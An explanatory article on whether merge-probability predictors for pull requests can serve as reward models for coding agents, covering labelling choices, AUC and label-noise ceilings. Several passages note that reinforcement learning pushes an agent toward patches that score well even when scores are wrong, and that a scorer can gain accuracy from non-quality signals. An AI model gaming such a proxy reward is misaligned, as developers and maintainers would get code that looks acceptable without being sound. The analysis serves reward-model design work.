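# Using merge-probability predictors as reward models for code generation

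## Pull requests, merge predictors and reward models

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project's code. Automated checks and other people examine it, and it is then merged into the project, closed without merging, or left open. For almost twenty years, researchers have trained classifiers on records of these decisions to estimate whether a project's maintainers will merge a given request. The purpose was to let reviewers with long queues start with the requests most likely to be merged.

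Merge predictors could also help train coding agents, which are language-model systems that read a codebase, edit its files and run its tests. Developers who train an agent need a way to score its patches, and they could use the predicted probability that a patch will be merged by a maintainer (anyone with the right to merge changes into a project). Whether this score is sound depends a good deal on how maintainers decide what to merge.

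### From submission to merge

Suppose a programmer finds that the date parser in an open-source library crashes on 29 February. She makes her own copy of the repository, called a fork, writes the fix there, and opens a pull request with a short description. On a small team where she had write access, she would more likely work on a separate branch of the shared repository. GitHub's documentation page *Pull requests* lists what a reviewer can then examine: the description and discussion, her commit history, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the lines she added and removed. If she marks the request as a draft, nobody can merge it until she marks it as ready.

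Usually, a server first builds the project with her change applied and runs the tests, a practice called continuous integration. Then a person reads the patch. *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development* (Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues) surveyed 749 people who handled pull requests on GitHub, most of them from busy projects, in the spring of 2014. Three quarters of the projects used continuous integration, and three quarters reviewed the code of every contribution. When respondents did not know the code, 42% passed the review to someone else. The reviewer may ask for more work, such as a test for 29 February or a variable name that fits the project's style. The programmer then pushes new commits and the checks run again, until someone merges the request, closes it or abandons it.

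Maintainers decide whether to merge a pull request. According to GitHub's *Merging a pull request*, anyone with push access can complete a merge, by default at any time unless the change conflicts with the target branch. Projects may add rules, and GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the main ones. A project can require a certain number of approving reviews from people with write access, or approval from the designated owner of the affected files. It can also require named checks to pass, though a skipped check counts as passing. A project can even have GitHub merge a request automatically once it meets every requirement. By default, these requirements don't apply to administrators. So a record of "merged" may mean that two reviewers read the patch carefully, or that an administrator merged it when nobody had read it.

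### What a merge predictor does

A merge predictor is a model that takes in facts about a pull request and outputs the probability that maintainers will merge it. Islam, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews*, built one named PredCR from 146,612 pull requests to LibreOffice, Eclipse and GerritHub. (These projects use the review system Gerrit, where a pull request goes by the name of "code change" and closing it without merging is "abandoning" it. The difference is one of vocabulary.)

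PredCR takes 25 numbers as input, all available when the author submits the request. Some describe the patch, including how many lines it adds, how many files it touches, and how evenly the edits are spread over those files. Others describe the text, such as the number of words in the description and whether one of them is "bug" or "fix". The rest concern people and projects, including the number of reviewers on the request, how many requests those reviewers have recently handled, and the share of the author's recent requests that were merged. LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees fitted to the outcomes of past requests, turns the 25 numbers into the probability that the request will be merged. Islam and colleagues tested the model on requests submitted later than any in the training data.

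The PredCR paper illustrates the tool's purpose with an imaginary reviewer, Bob, who reviews requests in order of arrival or at random. Some of them are never merged (about 12% in the paper's data), and good ones wait while he studies them. With PredCR, he can sort the queue by merge probability and review the most promising requests first. Real reviewers faced similar pressure. *Improving the Pull Requests Review Process Using Learning-to-rank Algorithms* (2019) found that reviewers' output stayed roughly flat, at an average of one decision a day, while casual contributors drove up the number of submissions.

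Some tools for prioritizing pull requests predict something other than whether a request will be merged. *Automatically Prioritizing Pull Requests* (van der Veen, Gousios and Zaidman, 2015) describes PRioritizer, which is modelled on an email program's priority inbox and estimates which requests will see activity the next day. The tool's 21 trial users liked the overview it gave them but split evenly on whether the automatic ordering was useful, and 86% wanted to know more about how it worked.

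Mistakes do little harm in this setting. If the ordering is wrong, Bob reads a weak patch before a strong one, but he still makes the decision himself.

### AUC and F1

Researchers mostly report the quality of a merge predictor as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simpler meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen merged pull request has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmerged one. Take five requests. Maintainers merged three of them, to which a predictor had given scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and declined two, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Three merged and two unmerged requests make six pairs:

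| | Unmerged, 0.6 | Unmerged, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Merged, 0.9** | right order | right order |
| **Merged, 0.7** | right order | right order |
| **Merged, 0.4** | wrong order | right order |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five scores would not change it, although they would then be quite different as probabilities.

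F1 requires a cut-off. Say that the predictor counts every request with a score of 0.5 or more as a predicted merge. In the example that makes three predicted merges, of which two are real, and it misses one real merge. Precision is the share of predicted merges that are real, here 2/3. Recall is the share of real merges that the predictor catches, here also 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

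$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which again comes to 2/3.

A useless model can have a high F1 when most pull requests are merged. In the data of Islam and colleagues, 88% were merged, so a model that always predicts "merge" would have a precision of 0.88, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.94. Its AUC would be 0.5, because it gives every request the same score. An F1 for merges therefore means little without the base rate, the share of requests that were merged. Islam and colleagues also compute F1 for abandoned requests, which would be zero for this model.

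### What a reward model does

A reward model is trained to score what another model produces, and developers use the scores to choose, filter or reinforce those outputs. For a coding agent, it typically takes a task and a candidate patch and returns a single number. Some papers on coding agents use the term "critic" for a scorer that rates the whole run, including every file the agent opened and every command it tried.

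The simplest use is best-of-n selection, which leaves the agent itself unchanged. The agent writes n patches for the 29 February crash, perhaps eight, the reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the patch with the highest score. For a task $x$ and patches $y_1, \dots, y_n$, this is the $y_i$ that maximises $r(x, y_i)$.

Filtering training data changes the model trained on it. Developers run an agent on thousands of tasks, keep only the runs that score above some threshold, and train the agent, or a different model, to imitate those runs.

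Reinforcement learning uses the score directly in the training update. In one common scheme, the agent writes several patches for each task, and the training algorithm compares each score with the average for that task. If four patches score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.55. The algorithm makes the last patch more probable, in proportion to its lead of 0.35, and makes the other three less probable. A flaw in the scorer matters more here than in best-of-n selection, where it affects one choice at a time. As the updates repeat over many tasks and rounds, the agent's whole output shifts towards patches that score well, even if the scores are wrong.

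### Why merge records are attractive as a source of reward

Developers can get a reward for code without a learned model by running the tests. But a patch can pass every test and still fail review, because maintainers care about more than the behaviour that tests measure. Gousios and colleagues asked maintainers how they judge the quality of a contribution, and they mentioned conformity with the project's style and architecture, readable code, documentation, and changes no larger than necessary. Maintainers could consider these qualities when deciding whether to merge, but a test suite measures almost none of them.

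Merge decisions also exist in enormous numbers, and the labels are free. GitHub publishes its activity figures each autumn in *Octoverse* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) that maintainers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to 30 September 2026, or 3.5 million a day. The count generally covers both public and private repositories, so an outside researcher can collect only part of it. Even a small part would be far larger than any set of code reviews that a laboratory could commission.

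Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million requests, about six times the March figure. The true share is probably higher, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Rojas also reports that 87% of agent-started requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, which gives reviewers more to check. The volume has strained some communities enough for GitHub to introduce a cap on open pull requests, announced in its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026).

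The growth in AI-written pull requests is useful to anyone building a reward model, because the record now contains maintainers' decisions on the kind of patch the model would have to score. It also makes the older predictors outdated, because data such as PredCR's end in 2018, when nearly all authors were human.

### Forecasting a decision and judging a patch

A merge predictor is correct when it matches whether people merged the pull request, while a reward model needs to rank better code above worse. One model can do both only to the extent that maintainers merge the better code and the model's accuracy comes from the code itself.

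Little of PredCR's accuracy comes from the code. Islam and colleagues trained versions of it on one group of inputs at a time. The version trained on facts about reviewers reached an average AUC of 0.77, and the one trained on facts about the author reached 0.67. Facts about the patch gave 0.57, not far above chance, and the description gave 0.53. All 25 inputs together gave about 0.85.

If requests with active reviewers are more likely to be merged, a forecast for Bob's queue should use that. But it doesn't help with best-of-n selection. When one agent writes eight patches for the same crash in the same project, the author, reviewers and project are the same for all eight. That makes 13 of PredCR's 25 inputs, including the strongest predictors of a merge, identical across the candidates. The choice would rest on the other 12, which are crude facts about the description and counts of lines,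 files and directories. If two patches have the same description and the same number of changed lines in the same files, PredCR will output the same probability for both, even if one is correct and the other is broken. The headline figure of 0.85 is therefore the wrong one for this use. Even the 0.57 comes from comparing requests for different tasks, so it doesn't show how well the model would rank rival patches for a single task.

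Developers can remove part of the problem by leaving out the facts about people and having a language model read the patch itself. The label is harder to fix because it records the decision whatever the reason for it. The evidence on those reasons is mixed. When Gousios and colleagues had maintainers pick their top three grounds for rejection from a list, low technical quality came first (85% of projects), then failing tests (55%) and breaches of project conventions (48%). But Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014) examined the rejections themselves in a study of 291 projects and found that technical reasons accounted for only a small minority. Perhaps maintainers asked about rejection remember the bad patches and forget the routine cases. The survey's list, drawn from a reading of 350 rejected requests, included several routine reasons: a newer request solved the problem better, the project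 already had the feature, or the maintainers had put off the decision.

Maintainers can close a correct fix for the 29 February crash because somebody else's fix looked neater. A good merge predictor should try to anticipate that outcome, but a reward model trained on the same record gets a sound patch labelled "bad". Conversely, a scorer that ranked patches perfectly by quality would misjudge merge decisions that depended on a rival fix or a reviewer's availability, and could easily have a lower AUC on merge outcomes than PredCR.

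## Deciding what counts as an accepted change

A merge predictor learns from labels, usually 1 for a pull request that maintainers merged and 0 for one that they didn't. GitHub stores a merge time for each request, but a developer still has to make several choices before assigning labels, and some of them move a large share of the requests from one class to the other.

### Merges that GitHub did not record

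Suppose a maintainer wants to accept the fix for the 29 February crash, but her project doesn't use GitHub's merge button. She can merge the branch on her own computer and push the result. She can also copy only some of the commits (cherry-picking), combine them into one new commit (squashing), or apply the diff as a text patch, which loses the author's name. Then she closes the pull request by hand. Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014) point out in *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* that GitHub recorded a merge only when somebody used the site's own button, so a change accepted any other way looked like a rejection.

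To recover the missing merges, they applied four rules in order. A request counts as merged if

1. at least one of its commits appears in the project's main branch;
2. a commit in the main branch closes the request through GitHub's "fixes" convention, which suggests that someone squashed the original commits;
3. one of the last three comments contains the identifier of a commit in the main branch, along with a word such as "merged", "applied" or "pushed";
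4. the last comment before closing contains such a word.

In *A Dataset for Pull Request Research*, Gousios and Zaidman counted the merges each rule adds across 336,502 pull requests from 865 projects. GitHub recorded 60% of the requests as merged. The rules identified another 24%: 11% from shared commits, 3% from closing commits, 4% from commit identifiers in comments, and 6% from the last comment alone. The rules therefore reclassified six in ten of the apparent rejections as merges, leaving 16% of all requests unmerged.

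Gousios and Zaidman warn that the rules can miss merges and report false ones, and they trust the last-comment rule least. For example, if a maintainer closes a request with "we merged another fix for this", that rule labels the rejected patch as merged. When Gousios and colleagues read 350 requests that matched none of the four rules, they found that 19% had been merged.

The size of the undercount varies between datasets. *An in-depth study of the promises and perils of mining GitHub* puts it at almost 40% of all requests. Nadri, Rodríguez-Pérez and Nagappan (2021), in *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity*, used GitHub's merge time to label 2.5 million requests, then checked 557 of the apparently unmerged ones by hand and found that 152 (27%) had ended up in the project. Unmerged requests made up less than a fifth of the data, so the error affects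 only about 5% of all requests. This figure may be lower because more projects had started to use the merge button. But all the errors are in the smaller class, so a model trained on those labels would get more than a quarter of its "bad" examples from code that maintainers had accepted.

The four rules, together with a similar set from another group, identified 105 of the 152. Nadri and colleagues still left them out because they were studying whether contributors received credit, and in 58 of the 105 cases the contributor got none or it was unclear whether they did. For a reward model, it matters only whether the project took the code, so the rules are worth using with one change. A developer can discard the requests that only the last-comment rule matches instead of guessing whether they were accepted. This would remove 6% of the requests in Gousios and Zaidman's data.

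Both earlier studies also removed projects with very low merge rates, assuming that the rules had failed there. This check is reasonable, but it also removes projects that really do reject most requests, and their rejections are probably among the most useful examples for a reward model. Reading a few dozen requests from each doubtful project would be safer.

### Requests without a decision

Most researchers, including Nadri and colleagues, drop requests that are still open because somebody may yet merge them. This makes the acceptance rate look too high in the most recent months, because requests that will be rejected tend to stay open longer and so are more likely to be dropped. In the 2014 study, the median merged request closed after about seven hours and the median unmerged one after a day and a half.

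The alternative is to count open requests as unmerged. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026), a study of the Galaxy platform for scientific data analysis, reports results with both methods. With all requests included, those aimed at a development branch had 0.23 times the odds of being merged. Among decided requests only, they had 2.78 times the odds of closing without a merge, or 0.36 times the odds of being merged. For requests written by bots, the two methods give similar odds ratios (0.37 and 0.40). The treatment of open requests therefore matters for some inputs and hardly at all for others. Fitting the model both ways takes little extra work and shows which inputs are affected.

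Even when a request is closed, the decision may not reflect the quality of its code. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) examines nf-core, a community that maintains data-analysis pipelines, where 37% of bot requests were closed without a merge. Drafts and automatic template updates were also closed unmerged more often than other requests. A model trained on these examples can become more accurate by learning to recognise bots and drafts. A reward model will rarely have to score either, so its developer loses little by excluding them from the training data.

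A time limit settles most of the remaining cases. A request counts as merged if maintainers merge it within, say, 30 days, and as unmerged otherwise, whether someone closed it, abandoned it or left it open. Every request older than 30 days then has a label. In the data of Gousios and colleagues, maintainers completed 80% of merges within 3.7 days, 90% within 10 and 95% within 26, so this limit would mislabel fewer than one merge in twenty. A shorter limit would mislabel more merges, especially those that reviewers examined closely. Most merged requests took a median of 5 hours, but those with line-by-line review comments took a median of 45, so a one-day limit would label more than half of the commented requests as unmerged. These times come from human contributors in 2012 and 2013, so anyone setting a limit today should recompute them.

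### First submission or final version

A pull request often changes during review. The maintainer accepts or rejects the final version, but a reward model has to score patches that nobody has reviewed yet.

If a developer pairs the first version of a pull request with the final decision, some broken patches get the label "good" because a reviewer later repaired them. If the developer uses the final version, the label fits the code, which now includes the reviewers' work. Reviewers also tend to put that work into requests they hope to merge, so an added test or a round of tidying can reveal the outcome. This is leakage, which means the model uses information that did not yet exist at the point when it is supposed to make its prediction. Gousios and colleagues computed their inputs, including the number of comments, when the pull request closed.

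For agents, the size of the problem depends on the product. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi et al., 2026) examines 364 merged pull requests from five coding agents. A reviewer had visibly helped with 56 of them (15.4%), half through feedback that led the agent to revise its patch and half by adding commits. Reviewers had visibly helped with 29 of 49 merges for GitHub Copilot but only 1 of 167 for OpenAI Codex, so it hardly matters which version a developer uses with Codex data. With Copilot data, a sensible compromise is to give the top label only to first versions that maintainers merged unchanged, and a middle label to those that needed work.

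Finding the first version can take some effort, because squashing and rebasing (replaying commits on top of newer code) replace the original commits. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (2021) covers 65,006 merged pull requests from Apache's Java projects, and maintainers had squashed or rebased about a quarter of them. The researchers recovered the original commits from the event GitHub logs when someone overwrites a branch.

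### Would maintainers decide the same way again?

Even a perfectly recorded label may reflect who happened to review the request. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published some evidence on this in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, in which an agent's patch succeeds if it passes a set of tests. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models, mixed with 47 human patches that the projects had once merged. It did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

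The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. They were close to accepting the rest, and the disagreement was mostly about final details. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to something they could merge. The 68% figure is a rough estimate because it is based on 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% for human patches, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the agents' merge rate averaged about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Of the agent patches, maintainers reviewed only those that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. Some of the patches maintainers turned down did not fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored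 the project's conventions.

The conditions differed from normal review in ways that probably lowered the 68%. The maintainers had no continuous integration results to consult, and they were judging old issues against an old state of the code, possibly by standards that had changed since. METR was lenient in other respects, such as by telling reviewers to ignore missing tests. The agents had a single attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may differ for current agents.

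METR resubmitted human patches that projects had merged, but none that they had declined. A developer choosing labels can therefore use the experiment to estimate roughly how often reviewers would reject a merged patch on a second look, but not how often they would accept a declined one.

### What the two labels say about quality

Rejections are weaker evidence than merges. Besides the 364 merged agent requests, Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected ones, for a total of 717 cases. They drew them from 9,799 requests in popular repositories, after removing those on which only bots had commented. Two people classified each case and agreed closely.

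The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of the rejections, meaning that checks or tests did not pass or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being a duplicate, being replaced by a better request, or going a long time without activity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason, often because a maintainer had closed the request without comment. Clear failures made up 48% of rejections for Codex but 24% for Devin, so the label "rejected" means something different for each agent.

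Merges are better evidence of quality, though some merged patches need repair soon afterwards. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a merged one. Their candidates were fixes merged in the same repository within 30 days that touched at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to judge whether each candidate repaired that specific change, and a human check found that 90% of the fixes it confirmed were genuine. Of the agents' merges, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one.

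Over the period with data on both, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges needed a confirmed fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is fairly well supported, but both rates are low. They are also minimums, because the method misses repairs made in other files or after the 30 days, as well as defects that nobody has noticed.

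### How label errors limit the AUC

These errors put a ceiling on the AUC of even a perfect judge of code. Suppose that every patch is either good or bad, that a share $a$ of the "merged" labels belong to bad patches, and that a share $b$ of the "rejected" labels belong to good ones. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that if the errors are otherwise unrelated to the features of the patch, then

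$$\text{AUC}_{\text{labels}} = (1-a-b)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{quality}} + \frac{a+b}{2}$$

A perfect judge has an AUC of 1 on quality, so on the labels it scores

$$1 - \frac{a+b}{2}$$

The reason is clear from the pairs that make up the AUC. Take $a = 0.10$, which is only an assumption, and $b = 0.312$, the share of agent rejections due to workflow. Pick one merged and one rejected request at random:

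| Merged patch is really | Rejected patch is really | Share of pairs | Perfect judge agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | bad | 0.90 × 0.688 = 0.619 | always |
| good | good | 0.90 × 0.312 = 0.281 | half the time |
| bad | bad | 0.10 × 0.688 = 0.069 | half the time |
| bad | good | 0.10 × 0.312 = 0.031 | never |

When both patches are equally good or equally bad, the perfect judge ranks the merged one higher half the time. Its total score is 0.619 + 0.175, or about 0.79. If the patches rejected without a visible reason were also good, $b$ would be 0.643 and the perfect judge would score only 0.63.

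Neither value of $b$ is a measurement, since a duplicate can be badly written too and some of the silent closures must have been deserved. The value of $a$ is just as uncertain. If every human patch that METR's maintainers turned down counted as a wrong label, $a$ would be 0.32, and with $b = 0.312$ the ceiling would fall to 0.68. This estimate of $a$ is surely too high, since most of those patches were nearly acceptable. However, merges that GitHub failed to record would raise $b$ further.

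Under the formula, a scorer that ranks quality better also gets a higher AUC on the noisy labels, as long as $a + b$ is below 1. Noise still makes learning harder. Menon and colleagues derive a bound on the remaining error that grows by a factor of $1/(1-a-b)$, which is 1.7 in the milder example and 3.9 in the harsher one.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive the same relation but warn that label noise can still affect training in practice. Developers train on a smoother substitute for the AUC, and with common choices such as the logistic loss, the noise can change which model comes out best. A symmetric loss, for which the penalties at scores $z$ and $-z$ always add up to the same constant, avoids this problem, but its scores can't be converted into probabilities. Best-of-n selection needs only the ranking, though the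 lack of probabilities might be a nuisance for a reviewer's queue.

The weak point is the assumption that errors are unrelated to the features. Duplicates and neglected requests are likely to be more common in some projects, and among some authors, than others. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers error rates that vary between examples, but its AUC guarantees need extra conditions on how the rates vary. When errors depend on the features, a merge predictor can get a higher AUC than the perfect judge by learning to predict the errors. An AUC above the ceiling is then a bad sign in a reward model, because part of it must come from something other than quality.

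### Labels with more than two values

Some of these problems come from forcing every outcome into yes or no. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, propose code survival, the fraction of the lines an agent wrote that remain in the final merged change. They divide an agent's work into segments, each running from a user's request until the agent reports that it has finished. For a segment $s$ with commits $C_s$,

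$$\text{survival}(s) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the final merged diff}}{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines added or modified in } c}$$

Say the agent makes two commits to the date parser, one of 30 lines and one of 10. If 27 lines of the larger commit and 3 of the smaller remain at the merge, survival is 30/40, or 0.75.

Under a merge label, every segment that contributed to a request gets the same mark, even one whose code somebody later deleted. A survival label distinguishes kept code from deleted code, and it also lowers the score of a first version that a reviewer had to rewrite. However, Wang and colleagues could compute survival only where they could confidently trace a commit to a segment, so only 5,349 of their 151,837 segments (4%) have a survival label, compared with 6% for merge labels.

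Survival counts lines, so one fatal line in a hundred-line patch barely affects it, while harmlessly renaming variables can lower it a lot. It also doesn't cover anything after the merge. A developer who wants a yes-or-no label must pick a threshold for success, and Wang and colleagues tried both full survival and survival of at least one half.

Labels based on what happens after the merge can catch defects that the reviewer missed. One such label is the time until somebody reverts the change, undoing it with a later commit. This catches only serious problems, since maintainers can repair a small bug without undoing the whole patch. Labels based on confirmed later fixes also catch the smaller bugs. Counting all later edits would be a mistake, because good code often changes when the code around it does. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents' code was edited less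 often than human code, but more often to correct something.

Both labels require waiting. To observe a full 30 days after each merge, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to cut their agent data by one third, from 6,774 merges to 4,505. Agents whose merges came late in the data lost the largest share. Cursor kept only 153 of its 569 merges, while OpenAI Codex kept 2,049 of 2,834. A seven-day window would keep more of the recent merges but miss about half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for incomplete waiting times, avoids this trade-off by using each merge for as long as it was observed. The labels would still be imbalanced, since 203 of the 4,505 merges were repaired. Neither label exists for pull requests that maintainers never merged, so a developer can use them to grade accepted patches but still has to decide which rejected ones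 were bad.

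## Predicting merges from facts about the author, the project and the patch

A developer with labelled pull requests can build a merge predictor that doesn't take the code itself as input. For many years, researchers described each request with a few dozen numbers and used a standard algorithm to find the combinations that tend to go with a merge. Such models take little compute. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Early prediction of merged code changes to prioritize reviewing tasks*, trained one on 88,140 requests in 19 minutes on a desktop computer, and it scored thousands of new requests in less than a second. The models can also be fairly accurate, though most, like PredCR, rely mainly on facts about people and projects.

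### How a table of past requests becomes a probability

The training data form a table with one row per pull request and one column per fact, or feature, plus a column for the label. Suppose the programmer who fixed the 29 February crash has sent the library six earlier requests, and maintainers merged four of them. With some of the columns that Fan and colleagues defined, her row might look like this:

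| Group | Feature | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Earlier requests | 6 |
| Author | Share of them merged | 0.67 |
| Author | Recent activity | 1.17 |
| File history | Earlier changes to the files she edited | 14 |
| Patch | Lines added | 40 |
| Patch | Files changed | 2 |
| Patch | Spread of the edits | 0.81 |
| Text | Words in the description | 12 |
| Text | Description contains "bug" | yes |

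Two of these values need a formula. Recent activity counts the author's requests from the past 120 days, and a request that is $n$ days old counts as $1/(n/30+1)$. If she sent one request 30 days ago and two 60 days ago, the total is 1/2 + 2/3, or 1.17. The spread of the edits is the entropy

$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the changed lines that fall in file $k$. With 30 lines in the parser and 10 in a test file, it comes to 0.81. It would be 0 if all the edits were in one file and 1 if the two files had equal shares.

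A decision tree sorts the rows by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each row ends up in a "leaf" with the training requests that had the same answers. A random forest averages the outputs of many such trees, each grown from a random sample of the rows and a random choice of columns.

Because most requests are merged, a tree can make few errors by predicting "merge" almost everywhere. Developers therefore usually give the rarer class more weight. If the training data contain 8,000 merged requests and 2,000 unmerged ones, each unmerged request counts as four. A forest with only three trees might then treat the programmer's row as follows:

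| Her answers in the tree | Merged requests in the leaf | Unmerged requests in the leaf | Weighted share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge rate above 0.6; under 100 lines added | 160 | 10 | 160/(160 + 40) = 0.80 |
| Under 10 earlier requests; under 20 words | 120 | 45 | 120/(120 + 180) = 0.40 |
| Files changed under 20 times before; at most 3 files | 90 | 15 | 90/(90 + 60) = 0.60 |

The average score of 0.60 is too low as a probability because the weights quadrupled the ratio of unmerged to merged requests. A score of 0.60 means odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying these odds by four corrects for the weights and gives 6, which corresponds to a merge probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

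The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can affect which scores pass a threshold but not the AUC. The weights also have little effect on the ranking. When Fan and colleagues varied them from one fifth to twice the usual ratio, the AUC for Eclipse stayed between 0.706 and 0.717.

PredCR uses boosted trees. The algorithm learns from the same table but grows the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each leaf contains a number to add to a running score $s$, and the output is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the programmer's row gets +0.9, −0.3 and −0.2 from three trees, then $s$ is 0.4 and the output is again about 0.60.

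### From keywords to track records

Jeong and colleagues built an early predictor in 2009 from patches to Firefox and Mozilla's core code. Its features included the number of brackets in the patch, how often it contained keywords such as "boolean", "break" and "catch", and facts from the bug report, but nothing about the author's past. According to Islam and colleagues, Jeong's group suggested that authors could run the predictor on a patch before submitting it, to get feedback, and that a project could accept highly rated patches automatically. Both ideas treat the forecast as a judgement of the patch, which is also how a reward model's score is used.

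The features predicted merges only weakly when Fan and colleagues rebuilt the predictor for three other projects. Its AUC was 0.55 on Eclipse, 0.53 on LibreOffice and 0.59 on OpenStack. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they had no bug reports and had to drop the Java-specific keywords for LibreOffice and OpenStack. But Eclipse is mainly a Java project, so they could use the full keyword list there, and the AUC was still close to chance.

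Gousios and colleagues reported a far higher figure in 2014, an AUC of 0.94, for a random forest that used 15 features of 166,884 pull requests from 291 projects. The model classified 86% of requests correctly, only slightly more than the 85% or so that it would have got right by predicting "merge" every time.

The 0.94 is probably too optimistic for a forecast made at submission. But the comment counts and other features measured at closing can't be the main reason, because the forest did just as well with only three features that don't depend on the discussion: recent commits to the files involved, the size of the project's code base, and the number of files changed.

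The way Gousios and colleagues split the data may matter more. They drew their training and test requests at random, so both sets contained requests from the same project and the same weeks. The exact size of a code base nearly identifies a project at a particular time. A random forest could use it to match a request to others made to that project around the same time, including some submitted later, and predict from their outcomes. Logistic regression can't single out such narrow ranges of a feature, and it reached only 0.75 on the same data, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

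Fan and colleagues took on a harder task, predicting merges using only features meant to be available at first submission. They used 34 such features for 166,215 requests to Eclipse, LibreOffice and OpenStack. They sorted each project's requests by date, divided them into 11 equal windows, and tested on each window after the first, training on all the windows before it. The average AUC was 0.73, compared with about 0.65 for the features of Gousios and colleagues, adapted to the same task. The drop from 0.94 could have several causes, because the adaptation also changed the review system, left out two features and used a separate model for each project.

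An AUC of 0.73 is useful for sorting a queue. Of the fifth of requests that the model ranked highest, 95% were eventually merged, compared with about 84% of a random fifth. But at its normal cut-off, the model identified only 35% of the abandoned requests, and more than half of the requests it predicted would be abandoned were merged. This is the more worrying result, because a reward model has to identify bad patches.

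PredCR, tested in the same way, reached 0.86 on LibreOffice, 0.84 on Eclipse and 0.85 on GerritHub. Islam and colleagues also rebuilt the 34-feature model and ran it on the same data, where it reached 0.70, 0.70 and 0.74. A random forest with PredCR's inputs scored only about one percentage point below PredCR, so most of the gain must come from the inputs rather than from boosted trees. The main inputs PredCR adds describe reviewers and projects.

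LightGBM, the software behind PredCR, also reports how important each input was to the model. The 13 inputs that describe reviewers, authors and projects account for 75% to 81% of the total importance, depending on the project. The two most important on average are how long the reviewers have been registered and how many requests they have handled lately. The list of reviewers can change during review, so a rebuilt model should use the list as it stood at submission. A list taken from the finished record could reveal something about how the review went.

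### Which facts carry the signal

Fan and colleagues also trained a separate forest on each group of features, which shows how well each group predicts merges by itself:

| Features used | Eclipse | LibreOffice | OpenStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| File history | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Description | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Author's place in the collaboration network | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
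| Author's experience | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| All 34 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The code group has 13 features, more than any other group, but its AUC is only between 0.53 and 0.57. The features count lines, files, directories, programming languages and separate blocks of edits, so the size and shape of a patch are weak predictors of whether it is merged. None of the features depends on what the code does, and a model that reads the patch might do better.

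The author's past merge rate is the strongest single feature. Fan and colleagues compared its values for merged and abandoned requests using Cliff's delta, which was 0.33 on Eclipse, 0.39 on LibreOffice and 0.38 on OpenStack. Cliff's delta is twice the AUC minus one, so ranking requests by this feature alone would give an AUC of 0.67 to 0.70, close to the result for all 34 features. By the same conversion, ranking requests by the number of added lines, fewest first, would give 0.51 to 0.54.

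These figures for the merge rate may be a little high. Islam and colleagues found an error in the released code that could let an author's merge rate include requests that maintainers had not yet decided when the new request arrived. With corrected code, they obtained 0.70 to 0.74 for the 34-feature model, so the error probably didn't account for much of the original 0.73. The exact effect is hard to estimate because the two datasets differ.

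The number of requests an author has made before is another strong predictor. On OpenStack, authors with at least 134 earlier requests had 87% of their new ones merged, and authors with fewer had 78%. Among the same requests, the merge rate was almost the same for those adding fewer than 18 lines (83%) as for the rest (82%).

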